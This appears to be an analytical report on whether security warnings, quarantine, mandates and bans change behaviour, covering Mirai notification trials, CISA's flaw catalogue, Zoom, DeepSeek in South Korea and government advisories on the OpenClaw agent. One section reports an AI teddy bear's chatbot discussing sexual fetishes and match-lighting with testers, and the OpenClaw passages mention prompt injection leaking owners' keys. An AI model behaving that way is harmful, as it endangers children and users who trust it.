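| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, new instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
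| No notice (control group) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, old instructions (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| No notice, budget brand (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The email seems to have made little difference. Of the people who received it, 77% got rid of the infection, but so did 74% of the control group, who heard nothing. Quarantine had a large effect. Of the 40 customers in quarantine, 37 were clean after two weeks. At the control group's rate, about 30 would have been clean anyway, so quarantine cleared about seven of the ten infections that would otherwise have lasted.

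The groups were small, so the estimates are rough. A standard calculation from the head counts gives a range of about 3 to 33 percentage points for the benefit of quarantine, and from a 15-point loss to a 21-point gain for email. The trial is therefore good evidence that quarantine helped, but it could easily have missed a useful effect of email.

Many people recovered without help, some probably because they switched off or unplugged the device for their own reasons. About 37% of infections in the control group disappeared within an hour, and some of these may have been on devices that someone had briefly connected to another network, such as a friend's. Business customers recovered more slowly, perhaps because they leave routers and security cameras on all the time. But restarts cannot explain why the devices stayed clean, given how quickly Mirai returned in the laboratory. Only 5% of the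 97 customers in the earlier group had another infection in the following five months, and Çetin and colleagues admit that they have no good explanation for this.

### What quarantine adds to a message

Quarantine makes a message hard to miss and gives people a reason to act on it. In phone interviews with 76 customers, all 18 who had been through quarantine with the new instructions remembered reading the notice, compared with 6 of the 16 who had received only an email. Some of the others had suspected the email was a scam.

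Customers could take an effective step without fully understanding the problem. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. Many of them also unplugged a device, which does work. Around 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting something, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email.

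It is less clear whether better instructions helped. *Exploring Effective Notification Mechanisms for Infected IoT Devices* (Altena, 2018) analysed 190 customers of the same provider, the Dutch company KPN. Among them, quarantine with the old, technical wording did not measurably shorten infections compared with no notification, while quarantine with clear, numbered steps did. In the larger published sample, the difference between the two versions was small enough that it could have been due to chance. KPN also used the two versions in different months, so other changes could have affected the comparison.

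Rodríguez and colleagues ran a second trial to study what people did after receiving a notice. In May and June 2019, they assigned 177 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, email or no immediate notice, and later interviewed 95 of them. The notice listed five steps: identify the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password.

Of the 50 people interviewed who had received a notice, 46 (92%) said they had taken at least one of the five steps, but ten of them had taken only the first, which fixes nothing by itself. Only 12 (24%) said they had taken all five. Just 24 said they had changed a device's password, the most direct way to stop Mirai from getting back in. Some people found their own solutions, such as unplugging the device, updating its software or, in one case, taking it to a recycling centre.

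Following all five steps made a successful clean-up about 32% more likely, but receiving a notice mattered more than how closely people followed it. Three-quarters of those who read the quarantine notice said they acted at least partly to get their internet back.

Email seemed to do better in this trial. People who received one reported almost as many steps as people in quarantine, and 8 of the 11 interviewed got rid of the infection. But a fault in the provider's mail server left only 16 people in the email group, all customers of its budget brand. These customers may also have been unusually capable with computers, since about a third of everyone interviewed blamed the infection on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists.

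### Why email worked better in a larger study

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a different problem in 1,688 homes. Each home had a device that answered requests from anyone on the internet, which lets criminals use it to amplify an attack on someone else. In 113 homes, the device ran an open resolver, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks. In the rest, it ran a service that helps household devices find one another and should not be visible from outside the home.

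The provider's routine unintentionally created something close to an experiment. It received a list of vulnerable customers every day, in random order, and sent notices about these problems only on Thursdays. It quarantined customers until the spare places ran out, emailed the next ones, and did not contact the rest. The table compares the results with those of the two Mirai trials.

| Share who fixed the problem | First Mirai trial | Second Mirai trial (people interviewed) | Open devices |
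|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 74% | 51% | 53% |
| Email only | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Quarantine | 92% | 90% | 87% |

The results for email are almost identical in all three studies, but the number of people who recovered without a notice differs. In the first trial, so many infections disappeared unaided that an email could add little. Open devices are less likely to be fixed without a notice, because restarting them does not close them. The larger study also had 169 people in its email group and 1,000 who received no notice, so it could detect an effect that the first trial might have missed.

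Email may have done even better than the table suggests. Almost 30% of the customers without a notice appeared on the vulnerability list only once, often because someone had briefly connected a device at a weekend. The researchers counted these devices as fixed when they disappeared from the list. If these one-time cases were excluded, the share who recovered unaided would fall to roughly a third. The researchers also could not follow customers without a notice if their internet address changed, so some devices that seemed fixed may still have been vulnerable at a new address.

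The emails in these studies had an advantage over a public advisory because they came from a company the recipient already dealt with and told a particular household that it had a problem. An advisory tells everyone that some of them may be affected. Even Australia's official email alerts went to subscribers whether or not they were affected. A 22-point gain from email is therefore probably close to the best that an advisory without friction could achieve.

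### What friction costs

For every 1,000 customers with an open device, an email led to about 220 extra repairs and quarantine to about 340, but quarantine also had drawbacks. About 11% of customers who received a notice complained about the disruption, some because they could not work, and about 2% threatened to leave the provider. Another 16% refused to change their settings because they wanted the device to keep working as it did. One said that closing the connection would stop him from checking his security camera while he was out.

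Providers have little reason to accept these costs when most of the benefit goes to other people, whose websites stay online. Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of providers use quarantine, and suggest that governments may have to make providers partly responsible for infected customers.

Quarantine worked even though people could easily get around it. In the open-device study, 86% of people who released themselves from their first quarantine fixed the problem, compared with 90% of those who asked staff to release them. A short interruption was apparently enough for most people, without anyone checking whether they had told the truth. A second quarantine was less effective, since people who had ignored the first were often unable or unwilling to change anything.

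Browser warnings also interrupt people just as they are about to take a risk. In Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study, Firefox users clicked past about a third of certificate warnings, less than half the rate for Chrome. Firefox required more steps to continue, which may have deterred some people. It also remembered the sites a user had already accepted, so its users saw fewer warnings about sites they trusted.

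Those browsers are long out of date, but a later experiment helps to separate the effect of friction from the effect of understanding. Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning for *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), with a prominent button leading back to safety and the option to continue hidden behind a link. They had hoped to help people understand the danger better and concluded that they had failed, but nearly 30% more of all users turned back. As with Mirai, people made the safer choice without knowing much about the threat.

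### One list, two kinds of reader

A warning can also have a legal duty behind it. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began publishing a list of software flaws that criminals were already exploiting and for which a fix existed. A directive required federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw by a deadline, usually within three weeks in later years, but the list was only advice for everyone else.

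*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares federal agencies with other organisations, using internet scans by Edwards's employer, the security company Bitsight. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Agencies therefore missed this deadline almost half the time, despite being legally required to meet it.

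The duty was also fairly weak. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty under the directive for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. If the directive caused the difference, it did so through instructions, deadlines and reporting, without the threat of a fine.

It is uncertain whether the mandate caused the difference. Federal agencies may already have been faster before 2021, and Edwards does not compare the periods before and after. They may also have more staff than the average organisation in his data, and he found that larger organisations generally fixed flaws sooner. His scans covered only about a fifth of the flaws on the list, and only on systems visible from the internet. A better test would check whether federal agencies sped up more on listed flaws than on similar unlisted ones, and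 whether other organisations did the same. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) describes data on the effects of such mandates as scarce.

The list may have worked as advice too. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one, and most of them were under no obligation to act. But severity may explain part of that gap, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with about 30% of the others. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but administrators may have been reacting to the attacks themselves or to news about them rather than to the list.

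Edwards' figures on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, suggest the same thing. When ransomware gangs were using a listed flaw, organisations fixed it about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. CISA did not publicly identify these flaws until October 2023, near the end of the period he studied, so many administrators must have learned of the danger from another source or had other reasons to hurry.

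In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the directive with one that tells agencies to concentrate on high-risk flaws and put off low-risk ones. The new deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some known flaws now have no fixed deadline (*After Cheap Discovery*, 2026). The new directive also requires agencies to review their contracts with suppliers, which could put pressure on the companies that write the software. Herley's point that different security advice competes for limited time seems to apply even to organisations that are required to act on it.

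### From a warning to a ban: My Friend Cayla

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll that connected to a phone by Bluetooth and answered children's questions over the internet. In early 2015, a British security researcher showed that he could make it swear. In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded body, warned that anyone nearby could connect to the doll without a password and listen or speak through it. Consumer groups in Europe and the United States filed complaints with regulators.

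Parents could do little with this information except switch the doll off or get rid of it. The manufacturer could have required a code or a button press before a new phone connected.

In February 2017, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned the doll under existing telecommunications law. The law prohibited transmitters disguised as everyday objects, and the agency decided that a doll with a hidden microphone was one of these. The ban covered possession as well as sale. The agency told parents to destroy the doll but said it did not plan to take action against them.

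The ban was binding on shops, which faced penalties for breaking it, but it worked more like an advisory for families who already owned the doll, because nobody intended to enforce their legal duty. It kept new dolls off German shelves, but it is much harder to know how many old ones parents threw away. By the time of the ban, the weakness had been public knowledge for about two years, including two Christmas seasons.

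### From a voluntary code to a law: Britain's device rules

Britain tried to fix the devices themselves, starting with a voluntary code of practice for manufacturers. The government published the code in October 2018, with 13 guidelines for consumer devices. The first was to stop using default passwords, the weakness that Mirai exploits. The next two were to give researchers a way to report security flaws and to keep software updated. Only a few companies publicly promised to follow the code.

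In surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, about one in ten manufacturers of connected consumer products had a public policy for receiving reports of flaws in 2018, and about one in five had one by 2021. The surveys covered companies around the world, which had reasons other than a British code to improve. Even if the code caused the entire increase, about 80% of manufacturers still lacked a policy that costs little to publish.

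The government announced in January 2020 that it would legislate. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The law bans universal default passwords and makes manufacturers publish a contact for reporting flaws. They must also state how long they will provide security updates, though the law sets no minimum. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

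The law came into force five and a half years after the code and made only part of it compulsory. The voluntary stage was useful because it gave officials and manufacturers a set of requirements to test and argue about. But throughout that time shops could still sell cameras with a shared factory password, and someone who bought one in 2019 may still be using it.

Researchers could measure the law's effect by comparing Mirai infections in Britain and similar countries before and after April 2024. They would have to separate new devices from old ones, which the law does not cover. They might also underestimate the benefit, because a manufacturer that gives each camera its own password for the British market may do the same elsewhere.

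## Do warnings slow a viral app?

A viral app can gain most of its users before a regulator sends the developer a first letter. A warning might still slow the app by putting off new users or persuading existing ones to leave. It might also prompt an employer, an app store or the developer to act. The most detailed figures come from South Korea, where DeepSeek's chatbot spread rapidly in January 2025. Its use there then collapsed, and most of the drop came before the official warnings, although newspapers credited the warnings for it.

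### DeepSeek in South Korea, day by day

DeepSeek's popularity in South Korea peaked on 28 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday. On 4 February, the interior ministry asked central ministries and 17 regional governments in a notice to be careful with AI services. Bloomingbit's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings*, a Korea Economic Daily article, blames the government's warning in particular for cooling the public's interest. The article's figures, from the market tracker IGAWorks, do not support this.

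| Date | New installs | Fall since previous figure | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 171,257 | – | 191,556 |
| 29 January | 67,664 | 103,593 (60.5%) | 132,781 |
| 30 January | – | – | 96,751 |
| 1 February | 33,976 | 33,688 (49.8% over three days) | – |
| 2 February | 25,606 | 8,370 (24.6%) | – |
| 3 February | 23,208 | 2,398 (9.4%) | – |
| 4 February (ministry's notice) | 20,452 | 2,756 (11.9%) | 74,688 |

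By 3 February, daily installs had fallen by 148,049, which is 98% of the total fall between the peak and 4 February. Even if the notice caused all of the last day's drop, it would account for less than 2% of the decline. About 81% of the fall in daily users had also happened by 30 January, five days before the notice.

The notice was also not addressed to consumers. *Korean foreign, trade ministries block access to DeepSeek* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that it told public bodies not to share personal details with such services or trust their answers blindly. Reports conflict on whether the notice mentioned DeepSeek. *South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on security concerns, officials say* (The Star, 2025) quotes officials as saying it covered DeepSeek and ChatGPT, while *Why DeepSeek worries many but cheers others in South Korea* (Yoo, 2025) says it named no brand.

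The privacy commission urged caution with DeepSeek on 7 February, while admitting that it had not yet confirmed any specific risk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. This was much closer to a consumer advisory, but the published install figures stop three days earlier, so they cannot show how the public responded.

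### Separating the warning from fading novelty

Any estimate of the notice's effect depends on how many people would have installed the app on 4 February without it. Installs fell by 9.4% on the day before the ministry's notice. If they had fallen by the same percentage again, there would have been about 21,030 installs in South Korea on 4 February. There were 20,452, so the notice would have prevented about 580. But installs had fallen by an average of 17.4% a day over the previous two days, and at that rate there would have been only about 19,180, or 1,270 fewer than the actual number. Both assumptions are reasonable, but only the first implies that the notice reduced installs, and one day's figures are not enough to tell which is right.

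Comparisons with other places help a little to explain the Korean decline. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* reports that DeepSeek's worldwide website traffic also peaked on 28 January, at 49 million visits, and had fallen by 40% three days later. Windows Central's *Is AI all hype?* (2025) reports that by late February the app had dropped from first to 51st in Apple's American App Store. The shared peak date is strong evidence that fading curiosity drove much of the decline in Korea.

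However, Korea's decline was steeper than the worldwide one. Daily users of the app there fell by 49% between 28 and 30 January, while visits to the website worldwide fell by 30%. App users and website visits are different measures, but something local may have sped up Korea's decline. If so, it began before the ministry sent its notice.

ChatGPT is a weak comparison for DeepSeek within South Korea. Between 28 January and 4 February, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 22%, from 605,574 to 739,957, while DeepSeek's fell by 61%. The Korea Economic Daily treats this contrast as a sign that security fears drove people away from DeepSeek. But ChatGPT was an established product and DeepSeek had just had its launch rush, so their user numbers would probably have moved differently anyway. If the notice did cover both services, its text also gave people no reason to prefer ChatGPT.

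ChatGPT's fad a few weeks later is a fairer comparison. In spring 2025, South Koreans rushed to try a feature that turned photographs into pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT sees sharp drop in Korean users in May*, reports that new downloads fell 68% as the craze ended, from 4.66 million in April to 1.5 million in May. Monthly active users fell only about 5%, to 10.17 million. Installs of a popular chatbot can therefore fall sharply without a security scare, even when most of its users stay.

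Several other things happened in South Korea and abroad at the same time as the warnings:

- People returned to work after a holiday of nearly a week, when they had had time to try a new app.
- Newspapers reported on DeepSeek's data collection and its servers in China, so readers could have become worried without any official advice.
- Italy's data protection authority issued its order against DeepSeek on 30 January. Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*, describes South Korea as following Australia and Taiwan in blocking the app on official devices.
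- Employers blocked the app, which could reduce daily use even among people who still wanted it.

Workplace blocks on DeepSeek were partly an effect of the warning. South Korea's foreign and trade ministries restricted access the day after the interior ministry's notice, and may well have been responding to it. The technology company Kakao banned DeepSeek for work the day of the notice, and Samsung, SK and LG Electronics already required permission for outside AI services. The notice probably had most of its effect through such blocks, though some employers would have acted without it.

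### What the app-store removal changed

DeepSeek's app left South Korea's app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. DeepSeek had agreed to the suspension on the privacy commission's recommendation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Nam Seok, the commission's investigations director, said he knew of no other country where the company had voluntarily suspended its service. In Italy, DeepSeek had denied that European law applied to it, so the Korean commission's recommendation achieved more than the first order from the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator.

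After the removal, people could no longer get the app from the official stores. It is hard to say how many installs this prevented before downloads resumed on 28 April, because the number depends on how quickly interest would have faded, as the following estimates show. They start from the 20,452 installs on 4 February and cover the 71 full days without downloads.

| Assumed daily fall without the removal | Expected installs on 16 February | Installs prevented by 27 April |
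|---|---|---|
| None | 20,452 | 1.45 million |
| 5% | 11,050 | 215,000 |
| 10% | 5,780 | 58,000 |

The first row is not credible after a week of steep falls in downloads. The third is probably too low, because a decline tends to slow once the merely curious have gone. Worldwide, people were downloading the app about 300,000 times a day in early March, compared with an average of about 700,000 a day in February, according to Appfigures' *Is AI Here to Stay?* (2025). A figure in the low hundreds of thousands therefore seems plausible for South Korea. Some of the people who couldn't install the app would have used DeepSeek's website instead, so the removal kept fewer people from using the service than from installing the app.

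Existing users could keep using the app. Nam said DeepSeek had no suitable way to stop them and that blocking an internet service was difficult. He did not yet know how many people had downloaded the app. The commission later estimated an average of about 50,000 daily users over the month before the suspension, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). To measure the effect of Nam's advice to delete the app or withhold personal data, researchers would need the numbers of daily users and deletions for the weeks before and after 17 February, ideally with the same figures for a country where the app stayed in the stores and officials gave no warning.

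Some reporters looked for an effect in ChatGPT's figures instead. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reports that ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th, which it calls the day of the download ban, though downloads had stopped on the 15th. The 16th was a Sunday, so the 9% rise may only reflect people returning to ChatGPT for work or study on Monday.

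The clearest change was in DeepSeek's own conduct. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports the commission's finding that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without telling users or getting their consent. On 17 March, DeepSeek began letting users refuse to have their data used for AI training, and on 10 April it stopped sending the prompts. It also introduced age checks.

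The commission's power to investigate probably explains more of this than its public statements do. In April it issued its formal findings as a "corrective recommendation", which a company may refuse. But if the company accepts within ten days, Korean law treats the recommendation as an enforceable order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek accepted part of the advice and published a privacy policy in Korean when downloads resumed. The commission still could not confirm at that point that the prompts already sent abroad had been deleted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

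The relaunch did not bring the users back. DeepSeek had 270,000 monthly users in South Korea in November 2025, according to estimates from the research company WiseApp reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Koreans' Favorite Generative AI Apps* (2025). WiseApp had estimated 1.21 million users in a single week of January. The true fall is greater than the 78% difference between these figures, because an app normally has more users in a month than in a week.

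Lasting distrust and the ten weeks in which nobody new could install the app may each explain part of the decline. But DeepSeek also lost ground in China, its home market, where average monthly downloads fell by more than 72% from their level in early 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* attributes that fall to a delayed new model and complaints about quality. South Koreans also had more alternatives by November, when ChatGPT had 21.62 million monthly users there.

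Stronger restrictions do not necessarily reduce use either. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compares scientists' use of ChatGPT in countries with and without legal access to it. Among Asian countries where English is not an official language, which should have similar demand, lack of legal access made no detectable difference to use in the study's cleanest period. Scientists have strong reasons to get around a restriction and often know how, so casual users of a novelty app are probably easier to stop.

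### Zoom in the spring of 2020

Zoom, a video-meeting service, faced far more official criticism than most viral apps but kept growing. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices and schools, its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Strangers began joining meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, which became known as Zoombombing. On 30 March, the FBI's Boston office described two such attacks on Massachusetts schools. It advised hosts to keep meetings private, use a password or waiting room and stop participants from sharing their screens.

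Large organisations went further and restricted Zoom's use. SpaceX had already banned it, and New York City told its schools in early April to stop using it. Taiwan's government barred official use, Google blocked the program on employees' computers, and Singapore suspended its use by teachers after strangers harassed pupils in an online lesson. The bans might have been expected to reduce use, but Zoom's daily participants rose well above March's figure, to a peak of more than 300 million in April. Zoom first called these participants "users" and then corrected itself, because someone who attends three meetings in a day is counted three times.

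That growth does not show that the warnings failed. People were under lockdown and needed a way to work, study and see their families, so Zoom might have grown even faster without the bad publicity. Microsoft's rival service, Teams, went from 44 million daily users in mid-March to 75 million at the end of April, a rise of 70%. Zoom's count rose by about half between March and April, but the two figures are hard to compare because the companies measured different things over different periods, and Zoom had already grown enormously. The FBI had also advised hosts to take precautions rather than stop using Zoom, so those who set a password and carried on were following its advice.

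Zoom changed more than you would guess from its user numbers. On 1 April its chief executive, Eric Yuan, admitted that the company had fallen short on privacy and security. He stopped work on new features for 90 days so that engineers could fix problems. The dates help show which critics prompted which changes.

| Problem | Who raised it | What Zoom did |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone app sent data to Facebook | The news site Motherboard, 26 March | Removed the code on 27 March |
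| Flaws in the Mac program | The security researcher Patrick Wardle, around 1 April | Released fixes almost immediately |
| Strangers in meetings | Users and the press in March, the FBI on 30 March, New York's schools in early April | Extended password protection and turned on waiting rooms by default for free accounts from 5 April |
| Weak encryption | Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, 3 April | Introduced stronger encryption in late April |
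| Misleading claims about end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the provider from reading a call | The Intercept, 31 March | Offered it as an option from October |

The FBI's warning cannot have caused the first change, which came three days earlier. The FBI also did not mention the technical flaws that Wardle and Citizen Lab found. Yuan credited journalists and security researchers with identifying existing problems. Specific findings by outsiders therefore explain most of the listed changes much better than official advice does.

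The best evidence that the FBI's warning influenced Zoom is that Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms, two of the FBI's recommendations, by default within a week. But Zoom had published similar advice ten days before the FBI did, teachers were complaining loudly, and New York's decision meant Zoom could lose a school system with about 1.1 million pupils. The FBI probably added to the pressure, but Zoom might well have made the change without it.

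Large customers had bargaining power. New York City allowed Zoom back into its schools on 6 May, after the company agreed to security arrangements designed for them. The next day, Zoom reached an agreement with New York's attorney general, who had been investigating its privacy practices since March and had the power to sue. Zoom promised to maintain a security programme and test its software for flaws. In November, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over Zoom's encryption claims that required a similar programme. These bodies could check whether Zoom kept its promises, but the FBI's advice to hosts gave nobody that power.

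The new defaults also protected people who were unlikely to read a notice from the FBI's Boston office, such as grandparents setting up their first video call. Zoom became safer while its audience was still growing, which adoption figures alone would not show.

### The talking bear

A warning can change a supplier's conduct even when it doesn't come from an official. On 13 November 2025, the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published its tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The bear had talked to the researchers about sexual fetishes and explained how to light a match, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

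Both companies behind the bear acted within about a week. FoloToy, its maker in Singapore, suspended sales of all its AI toys and began a safety audit. OpenAI confirmed in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that it had cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. It is unusually clear that the warning caused these decisions, because FoloToy told PIRG it had stopped sales over the concerns in the report, and OpenAI suspended the company only after PIRG had published them.

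OpenAI did not make or sell the toy, but it supplied the model the toy needed, and it could enforce its own contract without waiting for a regulator. Unlike a halt in sales, its decision could also affect bears that families had already bought, if these still depended on its model.

When AFP later checked FoloToy's website, the bear was back on sale at the same price, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. The new model may have been safer, but OpenAI could no longer influence how the toy behaved. Changing supplier took FoloToy far less effort than designing a new toy, so a model company's refusal to serve a customer is a weak safeguard if a competitor will accept that customer.

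PIRG is not a public authority, so its report was not a safety advisory in the sense used here. It could not fine FoloToy or order a recall, but it had tested the product and had transcripts that any parent could understand. A regulator could publish the same kind of evidence. 80 Level's *AI-powered teddy bear found telling children about fetishes, where to find knives* reports that PIRG welcomed the companies' response but pointed out that AI toys remained practically unregulated. The episode did not oblige the makers of other talking toys to test theirs.

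## What happened after governments warned about OpenClaw

Between February and May 2026, authorities in the Netherlands, Thailand, China and Singapore published warnings about the AI agent OpenClaw. The agent kept spreading. The number of its control panels visible on the public internet roughly quadrupled between the end of January and early April, then fell by about a third by July. The clearest reports of people removing the agent come from China, where state employers restricted it in the same week as the main warning.

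### From release to warning

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. The first version with a control panel, the web page where owners run the agent, had come out on 5 January. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* that Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected systems, found two exposed panels six days later.

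Use of OpenClaw rose sharply in the last week of January. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from around 1,000 exposed instances, or running copies of the program, to 21,639 in under a week. Moltbook, a social network where agents post to one another, opened that same week and probably brought OpenClaw more publicity.

The Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, followed on 25 February with *OpenClaw* (2026). China's emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert on 10 March. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reported it that evening, and ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed it to Thai readers six days later.

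Other Chinese bodies soon issued their own warnings and guidelines. GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026) covers a notice for industrial firms. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) describes a warning from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security and guidelines that CNCERT wrote with an industry association. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) on 28 May.

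The table counts days from 25 January, the start of the week in which use took off.

| Date in 2026 | Who warned | Days | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Dutch data protection authority | 18 | Keep it off systems with sensitive data |
| 25 February | ThaiCERT | 31 | Run it in isolation with few permissions |
| 10 March | CNCERT (China) | 44 | The default settings are "extremely fragile" |
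| By 13 March | Industrial security centre (China) | 47 | Industrial firms need permission controls and audits |
| 13 March | Public security ministry's centre (China) | 47 | Many installations are open to the internet |
| 16 March | ThaiCERT | 50 | Relays CNCERT's alert |
| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association | 56 | Guidelines for users, firms, cloud hosts and developers |
| 28 May | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 123 | Use it more safely |

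The Dutch authority warned early enough to reach many people before they installed OpenClaw. Censys found only a quarter as many exposed panels on 31 January as it did in April. Singapore's advisory came more than five weeks after OpenClaw claimed over three million users, so much of the advisory's potential audience already had the software.

Others raised the alarm before the authorities did. In early February, the Dutch newspaper NRC ran an article calling the agent a "disaster waiting to happen", and a member of parliament sent the government questions about it on 6 February. Three days later, the security company SecurityScorecard reported tens of thousands of exposed systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). On the day of the Dutch warning, Constantinescu (2026) reported a much higher count in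 *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. A Dutch user who deleted OpenClaw that week could have been reacting to any of this coverage rather than to the official warning.

### What the warnings asked people to do

The Dutch warning was the strictest. PPC Land lists data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access among the authority's concerns. The government repeated the authority's advice 76 days later, when it answered parliamentary questions. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), State Secretary Aerdts urges people to be very reluctant to use experimental agents such as OpenClaw and to keep them off systems that hold private or confidential data.

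Singapore's advisory is friendlier. Its first sentence acknowledges that agents such as OpenClaw "offer real productivity benefits", and it directs readers to a government case study on using the software responsibly. It gives individuals six pieces of advice:

- Avoid installing the open-source version on a device that contains sensitive data.
- Run it from an account with few privileges, not an administrator's account.
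- Give it no access to passwords, personal details or records of your finances.
- Add a skill only if you trust its source and can check where it came from.
- Have a person approve any action that is high-stakes or cannot be undone.
- Install updates promptly and change the agent's access keys regularly.

Organisations get a separate, more demanding list. It tells them to use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with broad access, to log everything the agents do, and to test the safety controls before deployment. After an attack, they should rebuild the agent's whole environment, because a restart could leave tampered memory in place.

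Singapore's first piece of advice is almost the same as the Dutch authority's, despite the difference in tone. Under either, someone whose only computer contains bank records and family photographs would have to avoid OpenClaw. The warnings differ more for someone with a spare machine, because the Dutch authority still urges great restraint while Singapore explains how to go ahead.

CNCERT also advised precautions and did not tell the public to stop using the agent. The first measure in its list, which Coinlive reprinted, was not to open OpenClaw's default management port to the public internet. A port is a numbered channel through which other computers can reach a program. CNCERT also advised users to isolate the agent, manage its passwords and keys more carefully, control where plugins come from and follow security updates. Like ThaiCERT, it warned that prompt injection could expose the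 owner's keys.

Some of the advice was easy to confuse. ThaiCERT's March notice suggests turning off automatic updates for extensions, so that an attacker cannot use an update to add malicious code. Singapore advises people to update OpenClaw itself promptly, because its developers often fix security flaws. Both are sensible, but someone who remembered only "turn off updates" could end up running an agent with known flaws.

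The Netherlands would be a better place than China to study the effect of advice alone. Aerdts lists European laws that may apply to AI agents but mentions no order against OpenClaw. A survey commissioned in 2025 also found no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants in Dutch public bodies, although it probably came too early to include OpenClaw. A researcher would need figures for Dutch installs and deletions from January to March, and the same figures for a similar country. Counts of exposed servers are a poor substitute because a Dutch user can rent a server in Germany or Singapore.

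### How many people saw them

The view counter on ThaiCERT's February notice showed 2,292 views about three months after publication. OpenClaw had a claimed user base of more than three million by April, according to Khaleej Times. Even if every view came from a different OpenClaw user, the notice would have reached fewer than 0.1% of them.

That comparison is too harsh, since ThaiCERT mainly serves Thailand. If Thais used OpenClaw in proportion to their share of the world's population, Thailand would have had about 26,000 users, and the notice's 2,292 views would equal about 9% of them. The share of users who read it was probably lower, because security staff, journalists and people who had never installed the agent also read such notices. But the count is for an English-language page, and some Thais may have read about the risks in Thai.

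The March notice had 392 views about three days after publication. This is weak evidence that interest had fallen, because the February notice had been collecting views for much longer.

Page views also leave out people who heard about a warning only from the news. Both ThaiCERT notices are second-hand. The February notice summarises an article by the security company Malwarebytes and mentions the Dutch warning in one sentence. The March notice cites The Hacker News, a security news site, for CNCERT's alert. The Dutch warning took 13 days to reach ThaiCERT's readers by this route, and CNCERT's took six.

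Details of a warning can change when others repeat it. In ThaiCERT's summary, the Dutch authority had warned "organizations" about using experimental agents with sensitive data, but Aerdts's version was not limited to organizations. A Thai student with OpenClaw on a laptop might reasonably have concluded from this summary that the Dutch advice was meant for companies.

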